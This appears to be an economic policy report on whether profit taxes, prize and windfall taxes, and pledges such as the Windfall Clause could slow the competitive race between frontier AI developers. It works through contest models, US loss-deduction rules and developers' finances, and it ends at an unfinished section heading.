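# Profit taxes, compute taxes and safety-based levies as tools against AI racing

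## What racing is and which decisions a tax can change

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models. Training one takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which developers measure in chip-hours or arithmetic operations (FLOP). These companies pay the same taxes as any other firm, and in 2026 US politicians proposed many special taxes on top of these. A tax on AI could also be used to slow the competition between developers or make it less dangerous.

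Few of the 2026 proposals to tax AI were meant to slow racing. Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) lists reasons to tax the industry: raising public revenue, making companies contribute fairly, addressing the costs that data centres impose on their neighbours, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and checking corporate power. The bills are mostly about jobs. According to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, Senator Mark Kelly's bill would take 50% of excess profits and could spend the money on retraining displaced workers. Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax tokens, the small units of data that a model processes, at a rate that rises with unemployment. According to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), the revenue would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Akin's *Why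 New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) attributes the momentum behind Senator Ron Wyden's draft tax on data-centre receipts to affordability, local opposition and the need for federal revenue. In this debate, slowing AI down is an objection to the taxes. "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere," Senator Mike Rounds argued in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

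The AI companies themselves have called for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), asked for outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments. None of these steps is a tax. In November, he added legal speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest developers all endorsed slowing down (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* lists domestic and foreign competition, the profit motive and President Trump's resistance as the obstacles, but nothing physical prevents these companies from slowing down on their own.

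### Why rivals all go faster than they want

Racing means spending more, moving faster or spending less on safety than a developer would choose if its rivals did not do the same. A company that spends heavily is racing if it would spend less once it knew that its rivals would too, but not if it is spending because it expects many customers.

A developer that releases an earlier or better model takes customers from its competitors, but part of the danger from its haste falls on everyone, including people who never bought anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms fall on third parties, which leaves companies with too little reason to prevent them, and that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. If every developer responds by rushing, they all invest less in safety than they would prefer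 and hold about the same relative positions as before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this as a "race to the bottom".

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effects of the prize and the shared danger. In the model, three developers pass through a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each developer chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research. More research improves its odds of winning a commercial prize but usually raises the chance of a catastrophe that destroys all three companies' stakes. When the developers race, they put 50% of their compute into research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximises their joint payoff cuts research to 0.06% of compute, lengthens the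 period to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6%.

The mechanism is easiest to see in what Gan calls a hurdle: the amount by which one more month of delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a developer will accept the delay. Under the common rule the hurdle is just r, the monthly discount rate, because the only cost of waiting is that the money comes later. For a racing developer it is

Nr + κ(N−1)π

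where N is the number of developers, κ measures how strongly a month's head start shifts the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle comes to about 8.3% a month, against 0.25% under the common rule. Of that, 0.25 points are discounting. Another 0.5 points arise because each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The remaining 7.5 points are the contest for the prize.

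Gan then removes each force separately. Without the contest, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. If the contest stays but each developer has to count all the hazard from its own research, the risk falls only to 33%. So neither force alone produces the fast race. A developer that ignores two thirds of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize.

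These numbers deserve some suspicion. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario worked out by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that racing developers would spend half their compute on research, which means the model is not independent evidence that the contest is that strong. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead of 75%, the contest's share of the extra danger, averaged over the two orders of removal, falls from 65% to 44%.

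There is some direct evidence on behaviour, but it comes from volunteers, not companies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

Competition can also increase investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several firms that build products on it. Competition among the product firms generally pushes them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the supplier may invest too little because it does not collect the full benefit. A developer has no reason to run ahead of rivals who hold back if it thinks winning alone is more likely to ruin it than enrich it. It needs proof that they are holding back,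 which a tax does not provide. The developers in Gan's calibration do not fear ruin enough to hold back. Each would gain by speeding up again from the coordinated pace, so a voluntary pledge would not last.

### Five decisions

Economists call a decision that a tax can shift a margin. A developer in a race has at least five of them.

1. Entry. A cloud company decides whether to build a frontier model of its own or go on renting its chips to those who do.
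2. Total spending. A developer already in the race sets next year's budget at $15 billion or at $20 billion.
3. Compute. With the budget settled, it buys another 100,000 chips or hires researchers who can get more out of the chips it has.
4. The share given to safety. It decides how many of its chips and staff work on testing and controlling models, and how many on making them more capable.
5. The release date. A finished model does badly on a security test, and the developer either ships it on Monday or keeps it back for two months of repairs.

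A tax that changes one of these decisions can leave the others alone or push them the wrong way. A developer facing a higher price for chips might spend less on safety work, for example, or it might hire more people and spend as much as before. In Gan's model, developers choose only the split between research and customers. The safety share stays at 5%, and the research share determines the arrival date. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays arrival only from 18 months to 22.1, because the stock of chips keeps growing and a slower developer has more of them when it reaches each later stage.

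### The next dollar and the money left at the end

A tax on spending can change a developer's budget when a profit tax at the same rate would not. Suppose a developer expects one more dollar of spending to bring in $1.10. A 20% tax on spending turns the 10-cent gain into a 10-cent loss, so the developer doesn't spend the dollar. If the 20% tax is instead on profit, and the developer can deduct the dollar in full, it still gains 8 cents and spends the dollar.

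The decision to enter a race depends on the whole expected profit. Part of that profit may be rent, meaning profit beyond what is needed to make the investment worthwhile. If investors put $10 billion into a model, would have accepted $11 billion back and receive $15 billion, the rent is $4 billion. If a government took half of that rent, the investment would still have been worthwhile. Taxing rent is therefore an attractive way to raise revenue but has little effect on a race.

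A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges for each additional unit of an activity an amount equal to the harm that unit does to others. Whoever causes the harm then takes it into account when deciding whether to do more. If each extra $1 billion of training spending adds $200 million of expected harm to other people, the rate is 20 cents on the dollar.

For AI, the $200 million figure is the problem. Gan's two starting risks, 75% and 25%, differ almost fivefold in accumulated hazard, and a tax meant to match the hazard would have to vary by roughly as much. Gan's common rule also counts only the companies' own stakes and leaves out what a catastrophe would cost everyone else, so a tax that only reproduced it would be too low for the public. Taxing the hazard also doesn't deal with the contest between developers. A Pigouvian tax on the hazard would come close to making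 each developer count the full hazard of its own research, and Gan's model still gives a 33% risk when developers do so.

### Four developers and one prize

To compare taxes in dollars, this report uses an invented example in which four equal developers compete for a $100 billion prize. The winner takes all of it, and each developer's chance of winning is its share of total spending. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock.

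Let x be one developer's spending and R the combined spending of its three rivals, in billions. Its chance of winning is x/(x+R), so it expects a profit of

100·x/(x+R) − x

One more dollar of spending raises the expected prize by 100·R/(x+R)² dollars. The developer goes on spending as long as that figure exceeds one, and stops where

100·R/(x+R)² = 1

Since the four developers are alike, they all stop at the same x. Each one's rivals then spend R = 3x and the total is 4x, so the condition becomes 300x/(16x²) = 1, which gives x = 18.75. Each developer spends $18.75 billion, for a total of $75 billion. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning $100 billion, worth $25 billion, so it expects a profit of $6.25 billion. For a prize V and n developers, the same steps give spending of V(n−1)/n² each and an expected profit of V/n² each.

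| Developers | Each spends ($bn) | Total ($bn) | Each expects to keep ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75.0 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 80.0 | 4.0 |

None of the four developers wants this outcome. If all of them halved their budgets to $9.375 billion, their chances would stay at one in four and each one's expected profit would rise from $6.25 billion to $15.6 billion. But if the other three spend $9.375 billion each, the fourth does best by spending about $24.9 billion. All the expected prize money it gains comes from the other three, so its expected profit rises to about $22.1 billion and each of theirs falls to about $8.3 billion.

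The last row of the table shows that a fifth developer would expect $4 billion, so if entry cost $5 billion up front, only four would enter. Here, more entrants raise total spending but lower what each one spends. In Gan's model, more developers make each one race harder. The research share rises from 11% with two developers to 50% with three, and reaches the 95% ceiling with four. Gan's odds depend on the gap between arrival dates, and going faster raises a danger that all his developers share, whereas here it costs each developer money.

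The example leaves out safety, so nobody in it can be harmed and no developer can choose between a faster model and a safer one. In models that include that choice, a tax can have quite different effects. The prize stays at $100 billion however much the four developers spend, so the example treats the whole $75 billion as affecting only who wins, when in reality some of it would buy better medicine or cheaper software. It has one round and one winner, while actual runners-up keep customers. All four developers are equal, can borrow whatever they need and care only about expected profit. The volunteers who fell behind in the race experiment give reason to doubt that a lagging developer would behave like one that is level. The example also has no release date and doesn't distinguish between spending on chips and spending on salaries. The $100 billion is a round number that keeps the arithmetic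 simple, not an estimate of what winning would be worth.

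## How a tax on profits changes spending in a race

A tax on profits can leave a race exactly as it was. Suppose the government takes 30% of every developer's profit and pays back 30% of every developer's loss, an arrangement that economists call full loss offset. In the four-developer example, each developer then expects to keep

0.7·[100·x/(x+R) − x]

The tax shrinks the whole bracket, so the budget that made it largest before the tax still does. The developer keeps only 70% of what one more dollar of spending adds to its expected prize, but the dollar also costs it only 70 cents, because the state bears the rest. The developer stops where

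0.7·100·R/(x+R)² = 0.7

The 0.7 cancels, which leaves the same condition as before the tax, and each developer still spends $18.75 billion.

The tax in effect gives the state a 30% stake in all four developers. The winner makes $81.25 billion and pays $24.4 billion in tax. The three losers each get back $5.6 billion of the $18.75 billion they spent, so the state ends up with $7.5 billion. Each developer's expected profit falls from $6.25 billion to $4.4 billion, but no developer could raise it by changing its budget. A developer that fears large losses might spend more than before, since losing now costs it $13.1 billion instead of $18.75 billion.

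### A tax on the prize, with no deduction for costs

Now suppose the government takes 30% of the prize and lets nobody deduct anything. Each developer competes for $70 billion but still pays for every dollar of its spending, so it expects

70·x/(x+R) − x

and stops where 70·R/(x+R)² = 1. With R = 3x that becomes 210x/(16x²) = 1, which gives x = 13.125. Each developer spends $13.1 billion, 30% less than before.

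| 30% tax on | Each spends ($bn) | Total ($bn) | State collects ($bn) | Each expects to keep ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.75 | 75.0 | 0 | 6.25 |
| Profit, with full loss offset | 18.75 | 75.0 | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| The prize, with no deduction | 13.1 | 52.5 | 30.0 | 4.4 |

The developers expect to keep the same amount under either tax, but under one they spend $22.5 billion competing with each other, and under the other they pay that money to the state.

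Most real taxes fall between full deduction of costs and no deduction. If a developer can deduct a fraction d of its costs at tax rate t, its spending is multiplied by (1−t)/(1−dt). With half the costs deductible, each developer in the example spends $15.4 billion. A corporate income tax that makes a loss-making developer wait years to use its deductions works like a lower d.

Long before the AI race, economists studied this question in contests where companies spend money on lobbying to win something of fixed value, which they call rent-seeking. Glazer and Konrad (1999), in *Taxation of rent-seeking activities*, considered taxes on profits and on spending, including in contests where a firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending, as it is here. They derived conditions under which a tax raises revenue without reducing either the firms' effort or their profits. Katz and Rosenberg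 (2000), in *Some implications of corporate taxation for rent-seeking activity*, found that corporate taxes significantly reduce rent-seeking, favour established firms and can shut new ones out completely. Much of the disagreement is probably due to loss offset, because an established company can deduct the cost of a failed bid from its other income, while a new company has no other income.

A profits tax that doesn't directly change developers' budgets can still change who enters the race. Suppose that entering costs each developer $5 billion that it can't deduct, such as the profit it gives up by not renting its chips to someone else. Without a tax, the fourth developer expects a profit of $6.25 billion before this cost, so it enters. With a 30% profits tax, it expects $4.4 billion and stays out. The remaining three then spend $22.2 billion each instead of $18.75 billion, but total spending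 falls from $75 billion to $66.7 billion.

### The case for taxing rents as AI grows

The economists Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, want governments to get better at taxing rents because AI may erode the taxes they rely on now. Most rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages. If α is the share of national income that goes to capital and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is

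(1−α)/(1+ε(1−α))

Capital's share is about a third today, so if ε is 0.5, the ceiling is half of output. If AI raises capital's share to 90%, the ceiling falls to under 10% of output.

Governments would then need to tax something else. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxes on consumption at first, and warn against taxing the normal return to capital (the return investors need before they will invest), because that discourages investment. Taxing rent, the profit above the normal return, does not. Separating rent from the normal return has rarely been worth the trouble, but it would matter more in an economy where most income goes to capital and a few AI companies earn monopoly profits.

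In theory, a cash-flow tax separates rent from the normal return automatically. A company deducts the full investment in the year it invests, pays tax on everything that comes back, and can't deduct interest. The earlier investor puts in $10 billion, would have accepted $11 billion back and receives $15 billion. Under a 30% cash-flow tax, the investor puts in $7 billion after the deduction and gets $10.5 billion after tax. It needed $7.7 billion to make the investment worthwhile, so it keeps a rent of $2.8 billion, which is 70% of the original $4 billion. The normal return on the investor's own $7 billion is untaxed.

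Korinek and Lockwood point out that this works only if the state treats gains and losses alike, which is hard in practice, and that a high return may just be the reward for taking a risk. The four-developer example shows how large the second problem could be. The winner makes $81.25 billion on spending of $18.75 billion, but before the race each developer expected to make only $6.25 billion. Most of the winner's profit compensates for a three-in-four chance of losing everything it spent. If a government taxed that profit as pure rent and refunded nothing to the losers, it would in effect be taxing the prize.

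Korinek and Lockwood consider only taxes that raise revenue. They set aside taxes that steer behaviour or make developers account for the existential risk they create, so their argument is not about racing. When they call a rent tax free of distortion, they mean that it doesn't change what companies do, which means that companies already racing would keep racing.

### Would a smaller prize calm the race?

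The argument for using profit taxes against racing is that developers race for profit. If a government taxed most of it away, developers would have less to compete for and investors would put in less money. In the example, an 80% tax on the prize cuts each developer's spending from $18.75 billion to $3.75 billion.

The argument also holds for developers that care more about winning than about profit, as long as they can't run at an expected loss. Four such developers would raise their budgets until together they spent the whole $100 billion prize. A 30% tax on the prize reduces that spending to $70 billion. A 30% tax on profit with full loss offset leaves it at $100 billion, because the tax lowers their costs by the same share as the prize. A profits tax therefore slows a race only if it denies developers part of their deductions. A developer willing to run at a loss for prestige, national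 advantage or influence over how AI develops could ignore either tax.

The winner still takes the prize, even though the tax makes it smaller. If one developer halves its budget while its rivals keep theirs, its chance of winning falls from 25% to 14%, with or without the 30% tax on the prize. The tax reduces everyone's spending but makes it no easier for one developer to hold back alone.

Safety spending may also shrink. If each developer gives 5% of its budget to safety, the 30% tax on the prize cuts safety spending from $940 million to $660 million. This could matter if safety work needs some fixed amount of money to succeed, but less so if it only has to keep pace with capability research, which shrinks by the same proportion.

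A tax on the prize may also lead a developer to cut safety work more sharply than its other spending, because part of the reason to be careful is to protect the prize. Suppose a $1 billion testing programme would make a winning system 5 percentage points less likely to fail disastrously and earn nothing. The programme is worth $1.25 billion to a developer with a 25% chance of winning $100 billion, so the developer goes ahead. If the state takes 30% of the prize, the programme is worth $875 million and the developer drops it. The profits tax with full loss offset also reduces the programme's value to $875 million, but the deduction reduces its cost to $700 million, so the developer keeps it.

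The state could spend some of its $30 billion in tax revenue on safety research, but it collects that money from the winner only after the race is over.

### The gap between winning and losing

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race between AI developers, extending earlier work by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each developer picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system avoids disaster if it wins. Safety slows a developer down, the fastest one wins, and a disaster leaves everybody with nothing. Enmity, e, measures how bad it is to lose. At e = 0.5, a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster. If the leader's advantage in capability, Δ, is smaller than e, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e. With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the safety level is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster.

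Now suppose every developer promises to give away half the prize if it wins, and all of them value the donated money at 60 cents on the dollar. Bova and colleagues show that this does two things to the payoffs:

- It multiplies everyone's payoff, win or lose, by 0.8. This has no effect on behaviour.
- It multiplies enmity by 0.625, because losing to a rival that shares its winnings is less bad. The leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.64, and the chance of disaster falls to 36%.

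If the developers place no value on the donated money, the enmity multiplier becomes 1 and nobody is any safer. In this model, an ordinary tax at any rate below 100% would have the same result if the developers placed no value on its revenue. A tax on the prize did cut spending in the four-developer example, because developers there spend untaxed dollars on speed. Here they gain speed by putting the prize itself at risk, so the tax reduces what they could win and what they could lose by the same proportion.

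Gan's formula gives the hurdle that a racing developer demands before it accepts a delay. A 30% tax on everything the developers stand to gain leaves the contested prize at half of the total, so the hurdle stays at about 8.3% a month. A 30% tax on the contested prize alone lowers its share to 41% and the hurdle to about 6.9%, still far above the 0.25% of the common rule.

Moving money from the winner to the losers has a larger effect. In the four-developer example, suppose the state takes $30 billion from the winner and gives $10 billion to each of the others. Winning is then worth only $60 billion more than losing, so each developer spends $11.25 billion, and its expected profit more than doubles, to $13.75 billion. Developers might therefore welcome this. However, it would attract companies that enter only to collect the $10 billion, and competition authorities might object if rivals arranged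 it among themselves.

Public procurement, in which a government buys AI systems that meet its conditions, can narrow the gap or widen it. A $20 billion contract for the winner would raise each developer's spending to $22.5 billion, while contracts for the runners-up would lower it.

### Windfall taxes

A windfall tax applies only to profits above some threshold. Korinek and Lockwood suggest adding one to a general tax on capital, as a practical way to tax AI rents in an economy where AI systems own most of the capital. Senator Kelly's proposed tax on excess profits works on the same principle.

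Suppose the state takes half of any profit above $50 billion in the four-developer example. A winner that has spent x makes 100 − x, pays half of 50 − x, and keeps 75 − x/2. A loser gets no refund and is out the full x. If p is the chance of winning, a developer expects

p·(75 − x/2) − (1−p)·x

Solving this as before gives x = 18. The state collects $16 billion from the winner, and spending falls by only 4%, from $18.75 billion to $18 billion each. The tax discourages spending by shrinking the prize, but each dollar the winner spent also lowers its taxable windfall, which saves it 50 cents. The threshold weakens the tax further. If it were $100 billion, the tax would raise nothing and spending would not fall.

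This makes a windfall tax a reasonable way to collect money from a race that has already happened. It slows the race slightly and raises twice as much as the 30% profits tax with full loss offset. However, a winner would have good reason to book its profits in another country.

### The Windfall Clause

A developer could also promise in advance to share extreme profits. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies commit themselves, before any of them has a serious prospect of such profits, to donating a large part of whatever they could earn only through economically transformative breakthroughs. The rate rises with profits as a share of world output:

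| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output now exceeds $100 trillion, so the winner in the four-developer example would owe nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume world output will be $268 trillion. It would donate $488 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. For a company with a 1% chance of ever earning that much, they estimate the expected cost today at about $650 million, though discounting to 2019 at their 10% rate gives closer to $1 billion.

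O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Windfall Clause to help displaced workers, limit inequality, keep society stable and strengthen the norm that AI should benefit everyone. They concede that taxing windfalls might be better overall, but argue that a clause needs only the agreement of individual companies, while a tax needs a political majority, and that a clause can send money across borders. Bova and colleagues examined whether the clause would make a race safer. In one case with two developers, both do best by pledging the entire windfall, as long as they consider the donation no more than about 40% as bad as a disaster. They then gain nothing by beating each other, so they choose full safety.

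That requires a far larger pledge than the O'Keefe schedule contains, and it requires everyone to sign. An investor choosing between two equally promising developers will prefer the one that hasn't pledged part of its profits in the best case. Careful companies that sign would then find it harder to raise money, and a less careful company would be more likely to win. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise this danger and say that a good clause must keep signatories competitive with everyone else.

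A pledge could exempt new investors, so that only the shares that exist at signing carry the obligation. But if a company with 100 shares pledges half its windfall and then sells 100 new exempt shares, the pledge covers only a quarter of the windfall. Frontier developers raise money constantly, so after a few more rounds little of the pledge would remain. Paying the donation in shares instead of cash doesn't help either, because issuing the shares reduces the value of the other investors' holdings by as much as a cash payment would.

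Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed. No signatory is then at a disadvantage, but any one developer can block the clause by refusing. Their results also suggest that the leader will want to renegotiate once it knows how far ahead it is, although it would still prefer the original clause to none. A government can force companies in its jurisdiction to join by turning the clause into a tax. To get the same effect on safety, it would have to spend the revenue on something the losing developers value.

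## Taxes on profits while developers run at a loss

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax in the United States because they make no profits, as Ramzanali points out, so even a 90% profits tax would have raised nothing from them in 2025. The tax could still change how much they spend, because a developer considering another billion dollars of research must consider when it can deduct the money, if ever. In the four-developer example, a 30% profits tax did not change spending because the state refunded 30% of every loss, a refund that US law does not provide.

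### What OpenAI and Anthropic lose

| | OpenAI revenue ($bn) | OpenAI operating result ($bn) | Anthropic revenue ($bn) | Anthropic operating result ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13.1 | −20.9 | 4.6 | −8.1 |
| April to June 2026 | about 6.7 | −10.1 | 11.6 | +1.0 |
| July to September 2026 | about 10 | −10.9 | 17.0 | −0.6 |

OpenAI's figures are less certain because it has published no accounts. Its 2025 figures come from an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron made public. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, notes that the Financial Times verified the statement and that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, which also owns part of the company. The 2026 figures come from the Wall Street Journal, as reported in Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026).

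OpenAI doesn't expect to stop losing money soon. In September 2026 it forecast that it would burn $278 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a later report by The Information that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, even though it expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027.

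Anthropic is much closer to paying tax. When it filed to go public in October 2026, it reported an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) traces its losses back to 2023. It made its first operating profit in the second quarter. It made a loss again in the third, but according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), that quarter included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion. The analyst Jay Goldberg told Yahoo Finance that the company might be profitable for another quarter or two and then return to losses.

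The loss that made headlines was far larger, about $104 billion over nine months. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) explains that most of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar liabilities. The notes turn into shares, so Anthropic owed investors more as its shares became more valuable. Such losses don't normally reduce a company's taxable income. Anthropic's operating losses from 2023 to September 2026 total about $12.9 billion, which would save it roughly $2.7 billion in tax at the 21% federal rate.

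Employee stock options could save Anthropic much more tax. US companies can generally deduct the gain employees make when they exercise stock options, though some kinds of option don't qualify. Anthropic has 1.77 billion options outstanding, and at the $83 investors paid in its public offering, the shares behind them are worth $147 billion. The deduction would be smaller, because employees have to pay to exercise their options, but it could easily exceed all the company's operating losses so far.

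### Companies with profits to deduct from

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta also spend heavily on AI, but they have other profitable businesses. Ramzanali cites figures from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank, for the federal tax they paid and the tax breaks they received in 2025. If a tax break is the gap between 21% of a company's US profit and the tax it paid, the companies' US profits can be calculated from these figures.

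| | Effective federal tax rate | Tax breaks ($bn) | Implied US profit ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 7.9% | 18.4 | about 140 |
| Microsoft | 2.4% | 18.7 | about 100 |
| Meta | 3.6% | 13.7 | about 79 |

If Alphabet spends another $10 billion on research and chips, its tax bill for that year falls by up to $2.1 billion, while the same spending by OpenAI doesn't reduce its tax bill that year. This advantage is limited. On these figures, about $11 billion of further deductions would have eliminated Microsoft's 2025 tax bill, and about $13 billion would have eliminated Meta's. Beyond that, they would also have had to carry losses forward, but they could expect to use them within a year or two.

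Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a corporate minimum tax as one response to the inequality that AI causes, Roll Call reports. The United States already has a 15% minimum tax on the profits that companies report to shareholders, which applies to companies with more than $1 billion a year in such profits. A tougher version could collect more from Microsoft, but not from OpenAI or Anthropic, which report losses to shareholders too.

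### What US law does with a loss

Section 174A of the US Internal Revenue Code, which Congress added in July 2025, lets companies deduct the cost of research in the United States, including software development, in the year they spend the money. They must still spread the cost of research abroad over 15 years. Section 168(k) lets companies deduct the full price of chips and servers acquired after 19 January 2025 as soon as they start using them, but not the cost of data-centre buildings, which they write off over 39 years.

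These two rules create large losses early on. Under Section 172, a company can carry those losses forward indefinitely, but they can offset at most 80% of its taxable income in any later year. It can't use them to reclaim tax it paid in earlier years.

Suppose a developer loses $20 billion a year for five years and then earns $60 billion a year. It enters year six with $100 billion of accumulated losses. That year it can deduct $48 billion of them (80% of $60 billion), and it pays 21% tax on the remaining $12 billion of income.

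| Year | Profit ($bn) | Old losses used ($bn) | Tax under US rules ($bn) | Tax with immediate refunds ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, each | −20 | 0 | 0 | −4.2 |
| 6 | 60 | 48 | 2.5 | 12.6 |
| 7 | 60 | 48 | 2.5 | 12.6 |
| 8 | 60 | 4 | 11.8 | 12.6 |

The developer pays $16.8 billion over the eight years either way, but under US rules it waits years to benefit from its deductions. If it discounts future money at 10% a year and is certain to reach year six, the deductions are worth about 71% as much as immediate refunds. If it has only a one-in-four chance of ever making a profit, they are worth about 18% as much.

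A developer that expects losses can reduce the effect of the 80% limit. The law lets it spread its research costs over five years or more and write off its chips on the ordinary schedule instead of all at once. The deductions that fall in profitable years aren't losses carried forward, so the limit doesn't apply to them.

A developer that fails can't easily sell its losses to a profitable company. Section 382 limits how much of an acquired company's past losses the buyer can deduct each year to roughly the purchase price multiplied by an interest rate that the government publishes. If a developer with $50 billion of losses sold itself for $1 billion and the rate was 4%, the buyer could deduct $40 million of those losses a year.

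### When only the winner can deduct

In the four-developer example, three of the four developers lose everything they spend. If they have no other income, they never use their deductions. The winner pays a 30% tax on 100 − x, and each loser is out the full x. If p is the chance of winning, each developer expects

0.7·p·(100 − x) − (1 − p)·x

which is the same as 70·p − x + 0.3·p·x. The first two terms are the tax on the prize with no deduction, and the last is the value of the deduction to a developer that might win. With four equal developers, the point at which they stop spending is

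13.125/x = 1 − 0.3·(7/16)

The right-hand side is about 0.87, because the chance of a deduction lowers the cost of the last dollar to about 87 cents. Each developer therefore spends $15.1 billion, 19% less than without a tax. At the current US rate of 21%, each spends $16.3 billion.

The result changes when some developers have other income. Suppose two of the four are conglomerates, which can deduct their costs even if they lose, and two are start-ups, which can deduct them only if they win.

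| 30% profits tax | Each start-up spends ($bn) | Each conglomerate spends ($bn) | Total ($bn) | Each start-up's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone deducts | 18.75 | 18.75 | 75.0 | 25% |
| Only the winner deducts | 15.1 | 15.1 | 60.4 | 25% |
| Conglomerates always deduct, start-ups only if they win | 9.7 | 22.8 | 64.9 | 15% |

The conglomerates now spend more than they would without the tax, because their rivals spend less. Each conglomerate expects to keep $8.6 billion after tax, against $6.25 billion in the untaxed race, so it should favour the tax. Each start-up expects to keep only $1.2 billion, so a modest cost of entry would keep it out. Katz and Rosenberg found the same bias towards established firms in lobbying contests.

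The bias also affects safety work. The $1 billion testing programme from the earlier example is worth $875 million to a developer after a 30% tax. A conglomerate that can deduct the cost at once pays $700 million after tax, so it keeps the programme. A start-up with a one-in-four chance of using the deduction expects to pay $925 million, so it drops the programme.

In practice, the gap between the two kinds of developer is probably narrower. The runners-up in AI keep some customers and may eventually make enough profit to deduct their past losses. Investors whose shares become worthless can often deduct the loss from gains elsewhere. Start-ups also rent many of their chips. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. A profitable chip owner deducts the price of the chips immediately and may pass on part of the tax saving as lower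 rent, although the start-up still has to wait to deduct that rent.

### Do investors price in the tax?

An economist might reply that this delay doesn't matter. A developer that runs at a loss depends on investors' money, and investors pay for the after-tax profits they expect. A tax that investors expect in 2032 should therefore lower the share price, and so the developer's budget, in 2026.

Delay alone doesn't weaken a tax on profits. A 30% tax on a profit earned ten years from now also lowers that profit's value today by 30%, because investors discount the profit and the tax at the same rate. The four developers also spend their money before anyone wins the prize, yet a tax on the prize still cut their budgets.

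But a future tax reduces spending now only if investors expect it. If they see a one-in-five chance that Congress will pass a 30% tax on the prize, the expected prize falls by 6% and each developer's spending falls from $18.75 billion to $17.6 billion. A later Congress could also repeal the tax, so even an enacted tax on profits in the 2030s would have less effect on spending today.

Anthropic's public offering suggests that an expected profit tax might do little to limit a developer's cash. The company named AI-specific taxes among the risks to its business, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Investors still bought $81.3 billion of shares, and the price rose more than 34% on the first day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This doesn't prove that investors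 ignored the tax risk, since nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without it. But Anthropic received $79.4 billion by selling about 5% of the company. If investors had been certain that a tax would take half of all its future profits, Anthropic could have raised the same amount by selling about 10%, which would have left the founders with a slightly smaller share and let the company buy just as many chips.

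Anthropic also held about $132 billion before the offering and owes about $70 billion of its commitments within a year. OpenAI is more exposed to a change in investor sentiment. It recently raised $11 billion, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion, which is less than half of what it expects to burn in 2026. Alphabet can pay for AI from its advertising profits, so it depends much less on new investors. An expected tax would therefore put the most pressure on the companies that the loss rules already put at a disadvantage.

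### Levies paid in shares

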